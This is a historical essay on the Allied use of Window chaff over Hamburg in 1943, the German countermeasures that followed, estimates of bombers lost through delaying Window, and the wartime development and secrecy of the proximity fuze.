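Portal assumed that Germany would copy Window and calculated that Britain would still gain about fourteen bombers for every one the Germans gained. This was a better approach than asking whether Germany would copy it. But his calculation assumed a fixed number of German raids. If foil made raids on England much safer, the Luftwaffe might send more of them, and a count of aircraft would not include the people they killed.

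Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, raised something close to this objection at the final conference on 15 July, five days after the landings in Sicily. He remembered what civilians had endured in 1940 and 1941 and doubted that the civil defence services could take the strain again. He suggested bombing the German airfields in western Europe first, and said he would have to raise Window in the War Cabinet. Portal replied that attacking the bases would be a waste of effort because the German bomber force was "weak, badly trained and fully extended".

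The Chiefs of Staff told the meeting that if Window had come into use on 1 April, it might have saved 286 bombers and their crews, a quarter of Bomber Command's front line. Their figure was larger than Portal's mainly because they counted more losses, 858 aircraft. Both calculations assumed that Window would save about one in three of the bombers that were being lost.

Churchill said the matter was too technical for the Cabinet and that he would take responsibility himself. Morrison then agreed. History Learning Site credits the War Cabinet with the decision, but Churchill's intervention kept the matter from reaching it. Bomber Command could drop Window from 23 July.

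### The first night over Hamburg

On the night of 24 July 1943, Bomber Command sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg: 347 Lancasters, 246 Halifaxes, 125 Stirlings and 73 Wellingtons. They flew well to the north over the North Sea, then turned towards the city from the north-west, crossing the coast by the Elbe estuary.

Crews had orders to drop one bundle of Window a minute, starting at seven and a half degrees east, a little short of Heligoland, and continuing until they had passed seven degrees east on the way home. Each bundle held about 2,000 strips. At first crews pushed the bundles out through any convenient opening. The National Interest's *This Crushed Hitler* reports that within weeks the Lancasters had a chute in the nose, and that the makers blackened the shiny side of the foil so that searchlights would not pick out the clouds.

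O'Dell estimates that 746 bombers dropped 92 million strips. That is about 62 bundles per bomber, which would have taken roughly an hour to drop. This fits the distance the bombers had to cover.

He also repeats the common claim that the strips looked like a force of 11,000 bombers. History Learning Site says a German radar station on Heligoland reported this number, but it is probably a later calculation. The same account gives each cloud a useful life of fifteen minutes, so 746 aircraft each dropping one bundle a minute would keep about 11,190 clouds in the air at once. The station did report a mass of echoes that looked like aircraft but stood still or moved slowly, and said that they made the real aircraft extremely difficult to find.

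The Würzburg radars were almost useless, and the defences that depended on them all failed at the same time. Ground controllers could no longer track a bomber and a fighter and guide one to the other. One controller was heard telling his pilots that there were too many hostile aircraft and that he could not control them. The fighters' own radar was no better, and one pilot recalled picking up nonexistent targets everywhere.

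Searchlights waved about the sky when they would normally have followed a radar-guided master light. The gunners gave up aiming at individual aircraft and fired barrages. The British had stopped their usual jamming of the German controllers' radio so that they could listen for Window's effects, and they heard panic and confusion.

Twelve bombers, 1.5 per cent of the force, failed to return. Fighters probably shot down five or six and guns about the same number. Another 31 came back damaged.

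### Nine nights and the dead

Bomber Command returned three more times by 2 August.

| Night | Aircraft sent | Lost | Loss rate | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24/25 July | 791 | 12 | 1.5% | 31 |
| 27/28 July | 787 | 17 | 2.2% | 49 |
| 29/30 July | 777 | 27 | 3.5% | 43 |
| 2/3 August | 740 | 30 | 4.1% | 51 |
| All four | 3,095 | 86 | 2.8% | 174 |

Some accounts list one more loss on the third night, for a total of 87. American bombers also attacked the city by day on 25 and 26 July, with 235 aircraft in all.

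The first raid killed about 1,500 people, and the second caused a firestorm. The marking aircraft dropped their flares close together over the east of the city, and the main force quickly set fire to the area around them. According to TWZ's *Horror Of ‘Firestorm’ Introduced By Europe’s Deadliest Bombing Raid 80 Years Ago*, a long hot summer had dried out the district's multi-storey working-class housing, and many of the fire crews were still fighting fires elsewhere. Thousands of people suffocated in the basements where they were sheltering.

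The raids killed about 40,000 people in Hamburg, most of them civilians. The exact number is unknown, but a historical thread collected by Togetter (2023) gives 37,000 to 42,000 as the most reliable range. In little more than a week, the raids killed about as many people as the entire Blitz had killed in Britain.

Window helped Bomber Command to attack Hamburg repeatedly, though it did not cause the firestorm, which depended on the weather, the buildings and unusually concentrated bombing. Losses normally rose when bombers returned to the same target, because the Germans could gather their defences there. On five raids against Essen that spring, Bomber Command had lost 4.5 per cent of its aircraft, and more than 15 per cent had come back damaged. At Hamburg it lost 2.8 per cent, and 5.6 per cent came back damaged.

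### How much of the fall in losses was due to Window?

In the last six heavy raids on Hamburg before Window, Bomber Command lost 6.1 per cent of the aircraft it sent. At that rate it would have lost 48 bombers on 24 July instead of 12, so Window would have saved 36. An Air Ministry estimate two days later put the saving at 78, which is hard to explain because the estimate's own loss rates give fewer than half that number.

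Even a saving of 36 aircraft may be too high an estimate, because some of the earlier raids probably took place before Bomber Command adopted the dense stream, which reduced losses without any foil. The average loss rate for the Ruhr campaign, 4.7 per cent, reflects the tactics of 1943 better, although the Ruhr had stronger gun defences. At that rate, Bomber Command would have lost 37 aircraft on the first night, which puts the saving at about 25. For all four raids, the two comparisons put the saving at between 60 and 100 aircraft.

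The route does not explain much of the difference. Hamburg is near the sea, so bombers spent little time over defended territory, but that was also true on the earlier raids. The approach from the north-west and a new frequency for Gee may have helped. The new frequency, introduced at the same time, reduced German jamming for a while and made it easier for crews to stay with the stream.

The first night was clear, with only a slight haze, which should have helped the German fighters and searchlights. O'Dell compares that night with a raid on Hamburg in similar conditions in July 1942, when the force lost 7.2 per cent of its aircraft. On the last night, the bombers flew into violent thunderstorms, and only about half claimed to have reached the city. The storms probably caused some of that night's 30 losses, so it is a poor test of how well Window was still working.

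Surprise mattered more. The loss rate rose from 1.5 to 3.5 per cent in five nights, over the three raids flown in good weather. By the third of these, the advantage over either of the earlier averages was roughly half what it had been on the first night. Some of this rise would have happened anyway, since losses at Essen had also climbed over the first three raids, from 3.2 to 6 per cent. But the Germans were already changing their methods by the second Hamburg raid, when controllers stopped trying to direct fighters to single bombers and instead broadcast the position of the whole bomber stream.

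Bomber Command's loss rate in the attack on Essen on 25 July was 3.4 per cent, compared with 5.4 per cent on its previous six heavy raids there. This improvement was smaller than on the first night at Hamburg, but neither Hamburg's geography nor complete surprise easily explains it. Essen had much heavier gun defences than Hamburg, and the Germans realised during the raid that the British were using foil.

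The small Mosquito bombers provide another comparison, because they flew separately over Germany without the protection of the main force's foil clouds. Between late July and mid-November their loss rate was higher than during the Ruhr campaign, while the heavy bombers' rate fell from 4.7 to 4.1 per cent even though many of their targets were deeper inside Germany. If the German defences had weakened for some other reason, the Mosquitoes should have benefited too.

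## 1941 to 1944: what Germany and Japan knew, and how they responded

German engineers tested foil strips long before Bomber Command dropped them on Hamburg. According to Gerhard Hepcke's *The Radar War*, Telefunken, which made the Würzburg radar, tested them on the Baltic in 1941. Hepcke spent the war examining captured radio and radar sets for the German aeronautical research institute, which ran a related experiment. The institute hung a star-shaped reflector from a parachute. The reflector looked like an aircraft on a Würzburg screen, but its lack of movement soon showed that it wasn't one.

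According to Hepcke, Göring ordered an immediate end to the strip tests so that nothing would leak. O'Dell dates the order to 1942 and says that Göring, horrified by the results, also banned experiments meant to find a defence. Neither author is reliable on details. Hepcke gives British losses on the first night at Hamburg as three bombers instead of twelve, and O'Dell dates the dismissal of Germany's night-fighter commander a year too early.

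*Düppel considerations* gives a wartime timetable that is inconsistent with a complete ban. On 29 October 1942 a section of the German air ministry called for immediate action against foil. In November a Dr Stützer lectured on possible defences, and on 10 December Hans Plendl, who led German research on high-frequency radio, received orders to start developing them. On 6 January 1943 the radar test station at Werneuchen, near Berlin, reported on the effects of foil and recommended investigating Professor H. G. Müller's technique for separating moving objects from still ones.

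Perhaps Göring banned only the dropping of strips, or relaxed a wider ban in the autumn of 1942. The timetable needs some caution because it dates from about December 1943, after foil had embarrassed the German air defences, and its compiler had good reason to list every warning and every step taken. Even so, it has no entry between the Werneuchen report and the first raid on Hamburg, more than six months later. By the time of that raid, the Germans had a promising idea for a defence, but no radar crew had the equipment for it.

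By the end of 1942 Jones's section knew that the Germans understood Window and were afraid to use it. It is less clear whether anyone in Britain knew how little the Germans had done to protect themselves against it. Knowing this would have given Jones a better argument for using Window than the one he had, because a technique can still be worth using by surprise against an enemy who understands it but has no defence.

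The origin of the German code name is uncertain. The radar historian Fritz Trenkle believed that it came from the battle of Düppel, fought in Schleswig-Holstein in 1864. Others have suggested that it came from a Berlin suburb of that name near the test site, or from the place where the Germans first picked up British strips. The last explanation cannot be right if the Germans were already using the name in 1942.

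### Japan's deceiving paper

Japan developed chaff independently. Hajime Sudo, a lieutenant commander in the Japanese navy, devised strips called *giman-shi*, or "deceiving paper". Japanese aircraft first dropped them in mid-1943, during night attacks in the Solomon Islands. The American radar that aimed guns and searchlights there, the SCR-268, used a wavelength of about 1.5 metres, which required strips about 75 centimetres long.

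This seems not to have influenced the British. *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961) describes the London meetings of that summer in detail but does not mention it. Still, it shows how weak the secret was. Engineers in three countries had independently come up with the same idea, which required only metal foil or coated paper. Britain could not have kept the idea to itself for much longer, though it could delay the first use of foil over Germany.

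### How to tell an aircraft from foil

On 10 August 1943, seventeen days after the first chaff raid on Hamburg, German engineers demonstrated an attachment for the Würzburg based on Müller's technique. They called it Würzlaus, and the first sets reached radar crews in mid-September.

Würzlaus relied on foil moving much more slowly than an aircraft. As an aircraft flies towards a radar, each pulse travels slightly less far than the one before, so the returning wave arrives at a different point in its cycle. Once the aircraft is half a wavelength closer (27 centimetres for the Würzburg), the round trip is one whole wavelength shorter and the pattern repeats. This happens about 370 times a second for a bomber approaching at 100 metres a second, but only 37 times a second for foil drifting on a wind of 10 metres a second.

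This difference shows up only if the radar sends out every pulse at the same point in the wave's cycle. An ordinary Würzburg did not do this, but Würzlaus added a steady oscillator that made the transmitter do so. Hepcke explains that foil then appeared on the screen as a slightly wavy echo, while an aircraft gave a different echo with every pulse and blurred into something like a squashed louse (*Laus* in German).

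The method would briefly fail to distinguish a bomber from foil when the bomber flew straight across the beam, because it would then be getting neither nearer nor farther away. A strong wind blowing towards the radar would also make the two harder to tell apart.

The second attachment, Nürnberg, let the operator hear through headphones the flutter that turning propeller blades cause in an aircraft's echo. A three-bladed propeller turning twenty times a second would produce a low hum of 60 cycles a second, while a cloud of foil would produce none. The engineers demonstrated Nürnberg on 11 September.

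Price says that both attachments were in wide use by November 1943, and that most Würzburgs had them by the spring of 1944. They let operators follow an aircraft through thinly scattered foil, but a heavy cloud could still overwhelm them. Hepcke estimates that bombers had to drop three times as much foil to blind a radar fitted with Würzlaus.

The Allies could drop three times as much chaff. The American Eighth Air Force, which bombed Germany by day from England, first used it over Bremen on 20 December 1943. Its monthly consumption rose from 40 tons in February 1944 to 355 tons in May. Harold Elliott, an engineer at the Harvard laboratory, had built a machine rather like a lawnmower that cut 8,000 strips a minute. The first 75 machines were flown to England in two aircraft in case one was lost.

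Würzlaus also worked badly alongside the German defence against radio jammers. Under a programme called Wismar, the Germans modified the Würzburg so that its crew could change frequency in less than a minute. But every change put Würzlaus out of adjustment, and readjusting it took considerable time, so a crew facing both foil and jammers had to choose which to deal with.

### Freelance fighters and a new radar

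Another German response needed almost no electronics and had begun before Hamburg. On 27 June 1943 Major Hajo Herrmann proposed sending single-seat day fighters over whatever city the RAF was bombing, where the pilots could see the bombers against the searchlights and fires. The fighters tried this over Cologne on 3 July, and the Germans credited them with 12 of the 30 bombers the RAF lost. After Hamburg the German air force adopted the tactic on a much larger scale and called it Wilde Sau, or Wild Boar.

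It worked well on the clear nights of late summer. But the day fighters had no equipment for flying blind, and many crashed on landing. O'Dell quotes a pilot who recalled having to search for the "duty hole in the clouds" and bale out if he could not find it.

A second tactic, Zahme Sau or Tame Boar, lasted longer. Controllers broadcast a running commentary on the position of the whole bomber stream, as they had begun to do at Hamburg, and twin-engined night fighters flew into the stream and looked for targets themselves. Window helped them in one respect, because the foil showed where the stream was. The Germans first used Zahme Sau in strength on 17 August 1943, when the RAF attacked the rocket research station at Peenemünde and lost about 7 per cent of the aircraft it sent.

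Some German officers had criticised the old box system as too rigid before Hamburg. Josef Kammhuber, who had built it, lost his command that autumn. Window made the boxes useless, which pushed the Germans into a reform they needed anyway.

The RAF then disrupted the commentary. Bombers broadcast engine noise on the controllers' frequencies, and German speakers in England gave the German pilots false orders. The Germans tried using music on a forces' radio station as a code, with waltzes meaning Munich and jazz meaning Berlin, until the British jammed the station too.

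The most effective technical reply was a new night-fighter radar, SN-2. It worked at a wavelength of about 3.3 metres, so the 27-centimetre strips in use were far too short to affect it much. Hepcke says it began to replace Lichtenstein in August 1943. Nobody could have designed, built and fitted a new radar in the few weeks after Hamburg, so work on SN-2 must already have been well advanced. By early 1944 most German night fighters carried SN-2.

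SN-2 worked on much the same frequencies as the Freya early-warning radar, and according to Price this hid it from Allied intelligence for several months. In July 1944 a German crew landed by mistake at Woodbridge in Suffolk with a working set, and the British were soon jamming the radar. The Germans had therefore had exclusive use of SN-2 for considerably longer than the British had of Window.

The change of radar also wasted one of the largest American jamming projects. Tuba, a ground transmitter weighing more than 170 tons, arrived in England in February 1944 to jam Lichtenstein from the Suffolk coast. By the time it was ready, Lichtenstein was almost out of service, largely because Window had made it useless. Price found no sign in the surviving German records that anyone had noticed Tuba.

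### How soon losses rose again

Webster and Frankland count 33 major raids on Germany between 24 July and the middle of November 1943, in which Bomber Command lost 695 of the 17,021 aircraft it sent. Excluding the four Hamburg raids, it lost 609 of 13,926, or 4.4 per cent, only 0.3 percentage points below the rate for the Ruhr campaign. The monthly rates from November and the figures for single raids in the table come from O'Dell.

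| Period or raid | Bomber Command loss rate |
|---|---|
| Ruhr campaign, March to July 1943 | 4.7% |
| Four Hamburg raids, 24 July to 2 August | 2.8% |
| Other major raids on Germany to mid-November | 4.4% |
| November 1943 | 4.1% |
| December 1943 | 4.4% |
| January 1944 | 6.3% |
| Leipzig, 19 February 1944 | 9.5% |
| Nuremberg, 30 March 1944 | 11.9% |

Most of the advantage was gone within weeks, and within six months the RAF was losing bombers faster than before Hamburg. In the five months to the end of March 1944 it lost 1,047 aircraft. Losses among Stirlings were so high that Harris withdrew them from raids on Germany in November, and in February he withdrew the older Halifaxes too.

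But these figures do not show that Window had stopped working, because other changes, none of them an answer to Window, had helped the night fighters. The winter raids went deeper into Germany, many of them to Berlin, which gave the fighters more time. The Germans had also learned to home in on transmissions from the bombers' H2S and from Monica, a radar meant to warn crews of a fighter behind them. Many night fighters now carried guns that fired upwards, so they could attack from below without being seen.

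Window seems to have kept protecting bombers from anti-aircraft guns. The proportion of aircraft that came home damaged, mostly by those guns, fell from 11.5 per cent in the Ruhr campaign to 6.6 per cent in the raids from the attack on Hamburg to mid-November 1943, though many of the later targets had fewer guns. O'Dell writes that the Germans doubled the number of their heavy batteries but shot down only slightly more bombers with them in late 1943.

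On the night of 24 March 1944, very strong winds scattered both the bombers and their Window foil. Radar-guided guns shot down 50 of the 72 aircraft lost, although fighters normally shot down nearly three times as many as the guns did. The wind may also have blown crews over defended areas they had meant to avoid, so these losses probably overstate how much protection Window gave. Even so, they would be hard to explain if Window had become useless.

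### Germany drops its own strips

Once Britain had used Window, the German high command let its bombers use Düppel. They had it over the Mediterranean within two weeks.

| First recorded use | Place | Time since Hamburg |
|---|---|---|
| First week of August 1943 | Mediterranean | 1 to 2 weeks |
| 5 September 1943 | Bizerte, Tunisia | 6 weeks |
| 7 October 1943 | Britain | 11 weeks |
| 2 December 1943 | Bari, Italy | 19 weeks |
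| 21 January 1944 | London, at the start of a new campaign | 26 weeks |

Germany therefore first used its own version of Window in the Mediterranean one to two weeks after Hamburg, and over Britain about eleven weeks after. Some accounts say that German bombers dropped foil over Britain six weeks after Hamburg, but they may have confused this with the raid on Bizerte, which took place at that time.

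Two weeks was too short for the Germans to have developed their own strips from those found around Hamburg. They needed a different length, and they were using heavy metallised paper cut to 79.5 by 1.9 centimetres, which suited Allied radars working at around 1.5 metres. They must have settled most of this beforehand. Cherwell was right that they would respond quickly, but British secrecy had not been holding them back.

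Price quotes a report by the American searchlight unit at Bizerte. Its crews lit up the leading aircraft at about 15,000 yards. The aircraft then turned back, and the crews' screens filled with echoes that did not move. The radars along the coast, facing the bombers, became almost useless. Radars further inland had little trouble, and the crews on the coast noticed that the false echoes faded when they tilted their aerials up to about 45 degrees. Allied night fighters kept shooting down the raiders.

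Few of these Mediterranean raids involved more than twenty bombers, and a force that small could not lay foil thickly enough to expect much benefit from copying Window. Twenty aircraft each dropping one bundle a minute would keep about 300 clouds in the air. The same calculation gives more than 11,000 for the first night at Hamburg.

The most destructive German raid to use foil hit Bari, a port in southern Italy, on 2 December 1943. About a hundred bombers sank more than two dozen ships, including one with a secret cargo of mustard gas, and killed over a thousand people. Some of the aircraft dropped Düppel, but the port was brightly lit for unloading and poorly defended, so the raid would probably have succeeded without it.

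At Anzio, where the Allies landed in January 1944, the Germans combined foil with radio jammers on the ground and in their bombers. Together these were effective against the SCR-268. Soon afterwards the Americans brought in twenty new radars, which neither the foil nor the jammers affected because they worked at much shorter wavelengths.

### The second Blitz

German bombers began returning to London in October 1943. World War II Today's *Airborne Interception over London* (2023) describes these raids as infrequent and at first something of a novelty for Londoners. The campaign that Cherwell and Morrison had feared came between January and May 1944. The Germans gathered about 500 bombers for it, some brought back from Italy, and the bombers dropped foil as they approached.

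In late February the bomber corps carrying out the raids reported good results. Each heavy bomber dropped 1,000 strips every half minute, starting 50 kilometres off the coast, then 1,000 every five seconds over the target. The Germans overheard British night fighters chasing one another and saw searchlights lowered, but the anti-aircraft fire remained accurate. The strips were 80 centimetres long, which suited the older radars used for searchlights and fighter control but not the newer sets that aimed the guns.

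The raids killed about 1,500 people in Britain, less than a twentieth of the number killed in the Blitz, and Germany lost around 300 bombers. Many crews could not find their targets. According to exq.pages.dev's *Operation Steinbock*, a weak source copied from an online encyclopedia article, one raid on Hull did no damage there, and people in the city did not know they were the target. That night, 103 crews claimed to have crossed the English coast, twice as many as the British counted.

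The second Blitz was small mainly because Germany had too few bombers and trained crews. By 1944 it also needed its factories and fuel for fighters. Better British radar helped, but does not on its own explain why crews missed whole cities. Portal had made the main point to Morrison in July 1943.

Webster and Frankland call the delay to Window perhaps the last achievement of the German bomber force, which they say ended its career as it had begun, with a successful bluff. This is a little unfair to the British in early 1942, who could not know that the bombers would stay in Russia, but it is a reasonable judgement of the November 1942 meeting and those that followed.

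### What the delay cost

A simple way to estimate the number of aircraft lost through the delay is to multiply monthly sorties by the fall in the loss rate that Window would have brought. With 5,000 sorties and a fall of two percentage points, each month of waiting would have meant 100 more aircraft lost.

The real figures are somewhat lower. Bomber Command flew about 4,300 sorties a month in the major raids of the Ruhr campaign. In March 1943 the Air Staff expected Window to prevent losses equal to 1.7 per cent of sorties, which comes to 73 aircraft a month. In July Portal estimated how many bombers Window might have saved since the beginning of April. His estimate works out at about 67 a month, and the Chiefs of Staff's estimate for the same period at about 83.

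These were all forecasts, and they assumed in effect that the Germans would not adapt. The loss rate at Hamburg fell slightly more than the Air Staff expected, to 1.9 points below the Ruhr average. In the other raids up to mid-November, it was only 0.3 points below. The second figure probably understates Window's effect, because the bombers were flying further and the German fighter force was growing, so losses would otherwise have risen.

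The delay lasted about sixteen months, from the approval of Window in April 1942 to its use over Hamburg. Bomber Command flew about 2,200 sorties a month in the second half of 1942. At that rate, it would have flown about 22,000 from May 1942 to February 1943. Adding the 18,506 sorties of the Ruhr campaign gives a total of about 40,500. The table shows what Window would have meant for aircraft and crews at different levels of effectiveness, assuming an average of six or seven men in each aircraft.

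| Fall in loss rate | Basis | Aircraft lost through the delay | Men aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | Raids after Hamburg, to mid-November 1943 | 120 | 800 |
| 1 point | A guess between the two | 400 | 2,600 |
| 1.7 points | Air Staff forecast, March 1943 | 690 | 4,500 |

The middle row is the most plausible, though it is only a guess. If the delay led to the loss of 2,600 men, most of them killed and some captured, it saved lives overall only if it reduced the chance of a second Blitz on the scale of the first by more than about six percentage points. A reduction that large was conceivable in the spring of 1942, but not by 1943, because so few German bombers were left in the west.

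The strongest objection to this estimate is that it assumes Window would have stayed equally effective from 1942 onward, although it could surprise the Germans only once. Window saved between 60 and 100 aircraft over the four Hamburg raids, and might have saved half as many with the smaller force of 1942. Waiting for a larger force therefore gained perhaps 30 to 50 bombers, too few to change the result much.

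Earlier German countermeasures could have mattered more. If Window had led the Germans to adopt Zahme Sau and SN-2 by the spring of 1943, the RAF might have fought the Ruhr campaign against defences like those of the following winter. At the January 1944 loss rate of 6.3 per cent, instead of the campaign's actual 4.7 per cent, it would have lost about 300 more bombers over the Ruhr. That would cancel most of the saving in the middle row.

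This is probably too pessimistic. Many of the losses in January 1944 were due to long flights to Berlin and to German devices that homed in on British radar, neither of which had anything to do with Window. The Germans also had fewer ways to counter Window in 1942. Würzlaus first appears in their records in January 1943, Herrmann did not propose Wilde Sau until that June, and SN-2 was not ready. They would have started work on countermeasures sooner but probably taken longer to finish, giving the bombers more time before the defences recovered.

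If the Germans had begun using foil earlier, it would have done most harm in the Mediterranean, where they first used Düppel and the Allies still relied on radars that it could jam. This makes the last part of the delay easier to defend. If the RAF had begun using Window on 1 May 1943, as the April conference recommended, the Germans would almost certainly have been using Düppel by the time of the Sicily landings on 10 July, when hundreds of ships lay off the beaches. By waiting from 1 May to 23 July, the RAF lost about 120 bombers on the middle estimate, or about 200 on the Air Staff's. The delay may have been worth those losses if jamming the fleet's radar could have endangered the landings.

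The case for withholding Window was much weaker in the five months after the meeting of November 1942. No landing in Europe was imminent, the German bombers were still mostly elsewhere, and the Air Ministry already had the report that the Germans understood Window. The RAF also did not use the time to prepare to use it. At 2,200 sorties a month until the Ruhr campaign began in March, and about twice that afterwards, the RAF lost something like 130 bombers to the delay in those months, on the middle estimate.

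## 1940 to early 1944: the proximity fuze and the over-water rule

Each bundle of Window dropped over Germany left some 2,000 foil strips on the ground that the Germans could study. But a shell fired over the sea sank whether or not it exploded, so the Allies could use the proximity fuze there while withholding it from fighting over land.

### A British circuit and an American shell

In October 1939 W. A. S. Butement, who designed radar for the British Army, proposed two kinds of radio fuze. With the first, an operator on the ground would follow the shell by radar and send a signal to set it off when it was as far away as the target. The second would carry its own transmitter and respond to waves reflected from the aircraft. Butement and two colleagues, Edward Shire and Amherst Thomson, formally proposed the second kind in May 1940. They tested a circuit in the laboratory by moving a sheet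 of tin in front of it, and in June they built prototypes to fire in rockets at targets hung from balloons.

The British used rockets for the proximity fuze because a rocket accelerates at only about 100 times gravity, while a shell in a gun barrel can reach 20,000 times. According to a 1950 report by N. E. Dilley, reprinted in the Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*, the British had considered a fuze for shells but thought that nobody could make one rugged enough before the war ended.

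In July 1940 a group of American naval officers and civilian scientists learned that two American companies were making thousands of vacuum tubes and photoelectric cells for the British Army, and suspected that the parts were for proximity fuzes. Rowland and Boyd describe this in *VT Fuzes* (1953), a chapter of the US Navy's history of its Bureau of Ordnance, which supplied guns and ammunition. A German agent in either company might have guessed the same.

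On 12 August the Bureau asked the National Defense Research Committee, a new body of civilian scientists, to develop a fuze of its own. The committee gave the job to Merle Tuve, a physicist at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, whose group became known as Section T after his initial. A month later the Tizard Mission, a British delegation sent to share military inventions with the United States, handed over the British results, including the circuit.

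Both countries later claimed to have invented the fuze. In September 1945, the British Ministry of Supply announced that it was a British invention, according to the newspaper report *Anti-Aircraft Fuse*. Richard Roberts, who led the work on the radio fuze under Tuve, agreed that the idea had come from England, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993). Tuve said that the British design was "not the one we made to work". These claims are compatible, since the British had a circuit that could detect an aircraft and the Americans built one that could survive being fired.

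German engineers had the idea too. Captured documents showed that they had begun work on proximity fuzes in the early 1930s. In November 1939 an anonymous German source sent British intelligence a design for one, along with a sample tube.

### How the fuze detected an aircraft

Section T also considered fuzes that would respond to sound, heat, magnetism, static electricity or light. It had nearly finished a photoelectric fuze by the late spring of 1941, but it could work only in daylight, and the Navy chose radio.

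The fuze screwed into the nose of the shell. A small metal cap at its tip and the steel body of the shell together formed the aerial. A vacuum-tube oscillator generated a continuous wave at around 200 megahertz, a wavelength of 1.5 metres, and also picked up the reflected signal.

A wave reflected from an aircraft slightly increased the current in the tube when it arrived in step with the wave the oscillator was producing, and reduced the current when it arrived out of step. As with the German Würzlaus, the pattern repeated every time the distance to the aircraft shrank by half a wavelength, here 75 centimetres. If a shell was closing on an aircraft at 500 metres a second, the current rose and fell about 670 times a second. Engineers call this ripple a beat. Its frequency is the difference between the frequency the fuze sent out and the slightly higher one that came back.

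An amplifier strengthened the beat while suppressing signals of other frequencies, such as the noise from vibrating parts. As the shell drew nearer, the reflection and the beat grew stronger. At about 70 feet, the beat was strong enough to trigger a thyratron, a gas-filled tube that works as a switch. The thyratron released the electricity stored in a condenser into a small detonator, which set off the shell.

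The fuze therefore responded to the strength of an echo and did not measure distance. This suited the way a shell bursts, because a shell throws most of its fragments out sideways, and a long thin aerial is also most sensitive to the sides and least sensitive straight ahead. The fuze reacted most readily to an aircraft in the path of the fragments. If the shell was heading straight for the aircraft, the weak forward sensitivity let the shell get close before it burst.

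The fuze also had to stay inactive until it was clear of the gun, and its designers used the shock and spin of firing to activate it. In later versions, the shock broke a glass capsule of liquid inside the battery, and the spin spread the liquid between the battery's plates. The spin also forced mercury out of a small chamber through a porous wall, removing a short circuit across the detonator. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the VT Fuze*, a 1962 history by the laboratory that grew out of Section T, gives the safety standard as no more than one burst near the muzzle in a million rounds.

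### Surviving the gun

At 20,000 times gravity, a part weighing one gram presses on its support as if it weighed 20 kilograms. The shell also spun nearly 500 times a second. The fuze's five tubes, each with a glass envelope and fine wires inside, had to fit with the battery and the other parts into a space about the size of a pint milk bottle.

Section T began by dropping hearing-aid tubes on concrete and found that some were surprisingly tough. Porter's *Recollections on the Development of Radio-Controlled Proximity Fuzes* (1983) describes the work that followed. In a centrifuge borrowed from the University of Virginia, one small tube withstood more than 20,000 times gravity. R. D. Mindlin, an engineer who had previously investigated the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, worked out how to calculate the strength of the wire grids inside the tubes. The engineers packed the parts in wax,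 and later in clear plastic so they could see what had moved.

They then fired the parts straight up from a home-made gun on a Virginia farm and dug them out with post-hole diggers. At the height of the programme they fired and recovered more than 600 test shells a day. Porter recalls that it took two days to recover a batch, find out what had failed, telephone the factory with a change and fire the next batch.

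Section T learned to make the fuze largely by examining shells it had dug up, so its members had good reason to worry about what a German laboratory could learn from a dud. But a German team would have had far fewer examples and could not have asked the factory for a better one.

By September 1941 a complete fuze had worked at the end of its flight, but many others went off early. One cause was an oscillator tube with two filaments, which vibrated out of step and produced a false beat. On 29 January 1942, 52 per cent of a batch fired in standard 5-inch naval shells burst correctly, triggered by the reflection from the water after a flight of five miles. The Navy would accept 50 per cent, a very low standard for ammunition, but time fuzes were so poor against aircraft that a proximity fuze that failed half the time would be a great improvement.

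In April Section T fired at a full-sized aircraft hung from a balloon, and on 12 August the new cruiser USS *Cleveland* tested the fuze against radio-controlled aircraft in Chesapeake Bay. The Navy had planned two days of firing, but the trial ended once the ship had destroyed all three available targets.

The accounts differ over how many shells this took. Rowland and Boyd count four bursts, as does Howeth, who was aboard, in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963). NavWeaps gives five shells, and Porter remembers fewer than a dozen fuzes. The counts may differ partly because some include only the shells that hit and others include every shell fired. Porter also remembers the last target falling on the second morning, while Howeth has all three destroyed early on the first day. By any of these counts, the ship needed far fewer rounds per aircraft than the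 hundreds that gunners were used to.

### Making millions

The Navy committed more than $50 million to preparing to manufacture the fuze before anyone had fired one at a real target. The RAF, by comparison, had kept Window ready for a year but still had too few strips and no launcher in April 1943.

Tubes were the hardest part to produce. In a September 1944 letter quoted by Johns Hopkins APL, Tuve described five companies that had all designed tubes able to survive being fired from a gun. One never got beyond laboratory quantities despite two years of expensive work on production lines. Another reached a maximum of 4,000 a day, and a third could not exceed 20,000 because its design was unsuited to fast production. A fourth made two million tubes of such uneven quality that Section T set them aside. The fifth was making 260,000 a day. Rowland and Boyd identify Sylvania as the only firm that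 managed both quality and quantity. By the end of the war it was delivering nearly half a million a day, compared with about 600,000 for the entire American industry before the war.

Assembly began in the autumn of 1942 at about 500 fuzes a day and passed 40,000 a day by the end of 1944. The price of a fuze fell from $732 in the experimental stage to $18 in 1945. American factories made about 22 million of them for a little over $1 billion.

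Perhaps a million people worked on the fuze or used it, and most of the factory workers did not know what they were making. The Navy classified even the words "influence" and "proximity". It called the device the VT fuze, usually explained as "variable time", which sounded like another clockwork fuze. The U.S. Navy's *VT Fuzes for Projectiles and Spin Stabilized Rockets* (1946) says the letters stood for nothing. These precautions seem to have worked against Germany, but they did not stop Julius Rosenberg, an American who spied for the Soviet Union, from stealing a working proximity fuze in the mid-1940s, though it was not the type for anti-aircraft shells.

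### What was the secret?

Tuve wrote that success did not depend on any basic technical idea, because all the ideas were "simple and well known everywhere". If he was right, a German engineer who opened a dud would have found nothing surprising in the circuit, which raises the question of what the Allies were protecting.

One thing Germany could have learned from a captured fuze is that such a device was feasible. The British had a working circuit in 1940 and still thought a fuze for shells was out of reach. Germany worked on at least thirty designs during the war, and none entered service. Allard, in *The Development of the Radio Proximity Fuze* (1982), attributes this to poor organisation rather than a lack of scientific ability. Competing groups divided the work, the armed forces did not say clearly what they wanted, and few people felt any urgency. Proof that one design worked might have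 given Germany a reason to stop the other projects and concentrate on that one.

An enemy who recovered a dud would also have learned how to mount the wires in a tube, pack the parts and build a battery that activated in flight, all of which had taken Section T two years and thousands of test shots to work out. But the enemy could not have learned from it how to make a quarter of a million good tubes a day, which most of the American companies that tried could not do even with Section T's help.

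Copying the fuze would therefore have taken much longer than copying Window. Section T took two years to get from its first tests to quantity production, with the American electronics industry behind it. If Germany had obtained a dud early in 1943 and copied it in half that time, German gunners would have had the fuze early in 1944. This is only a guess, and German factories might never have produced enough. But the Allies planned to bomb Germany heavily in 1944, so a copy that took a year could still have done harm.

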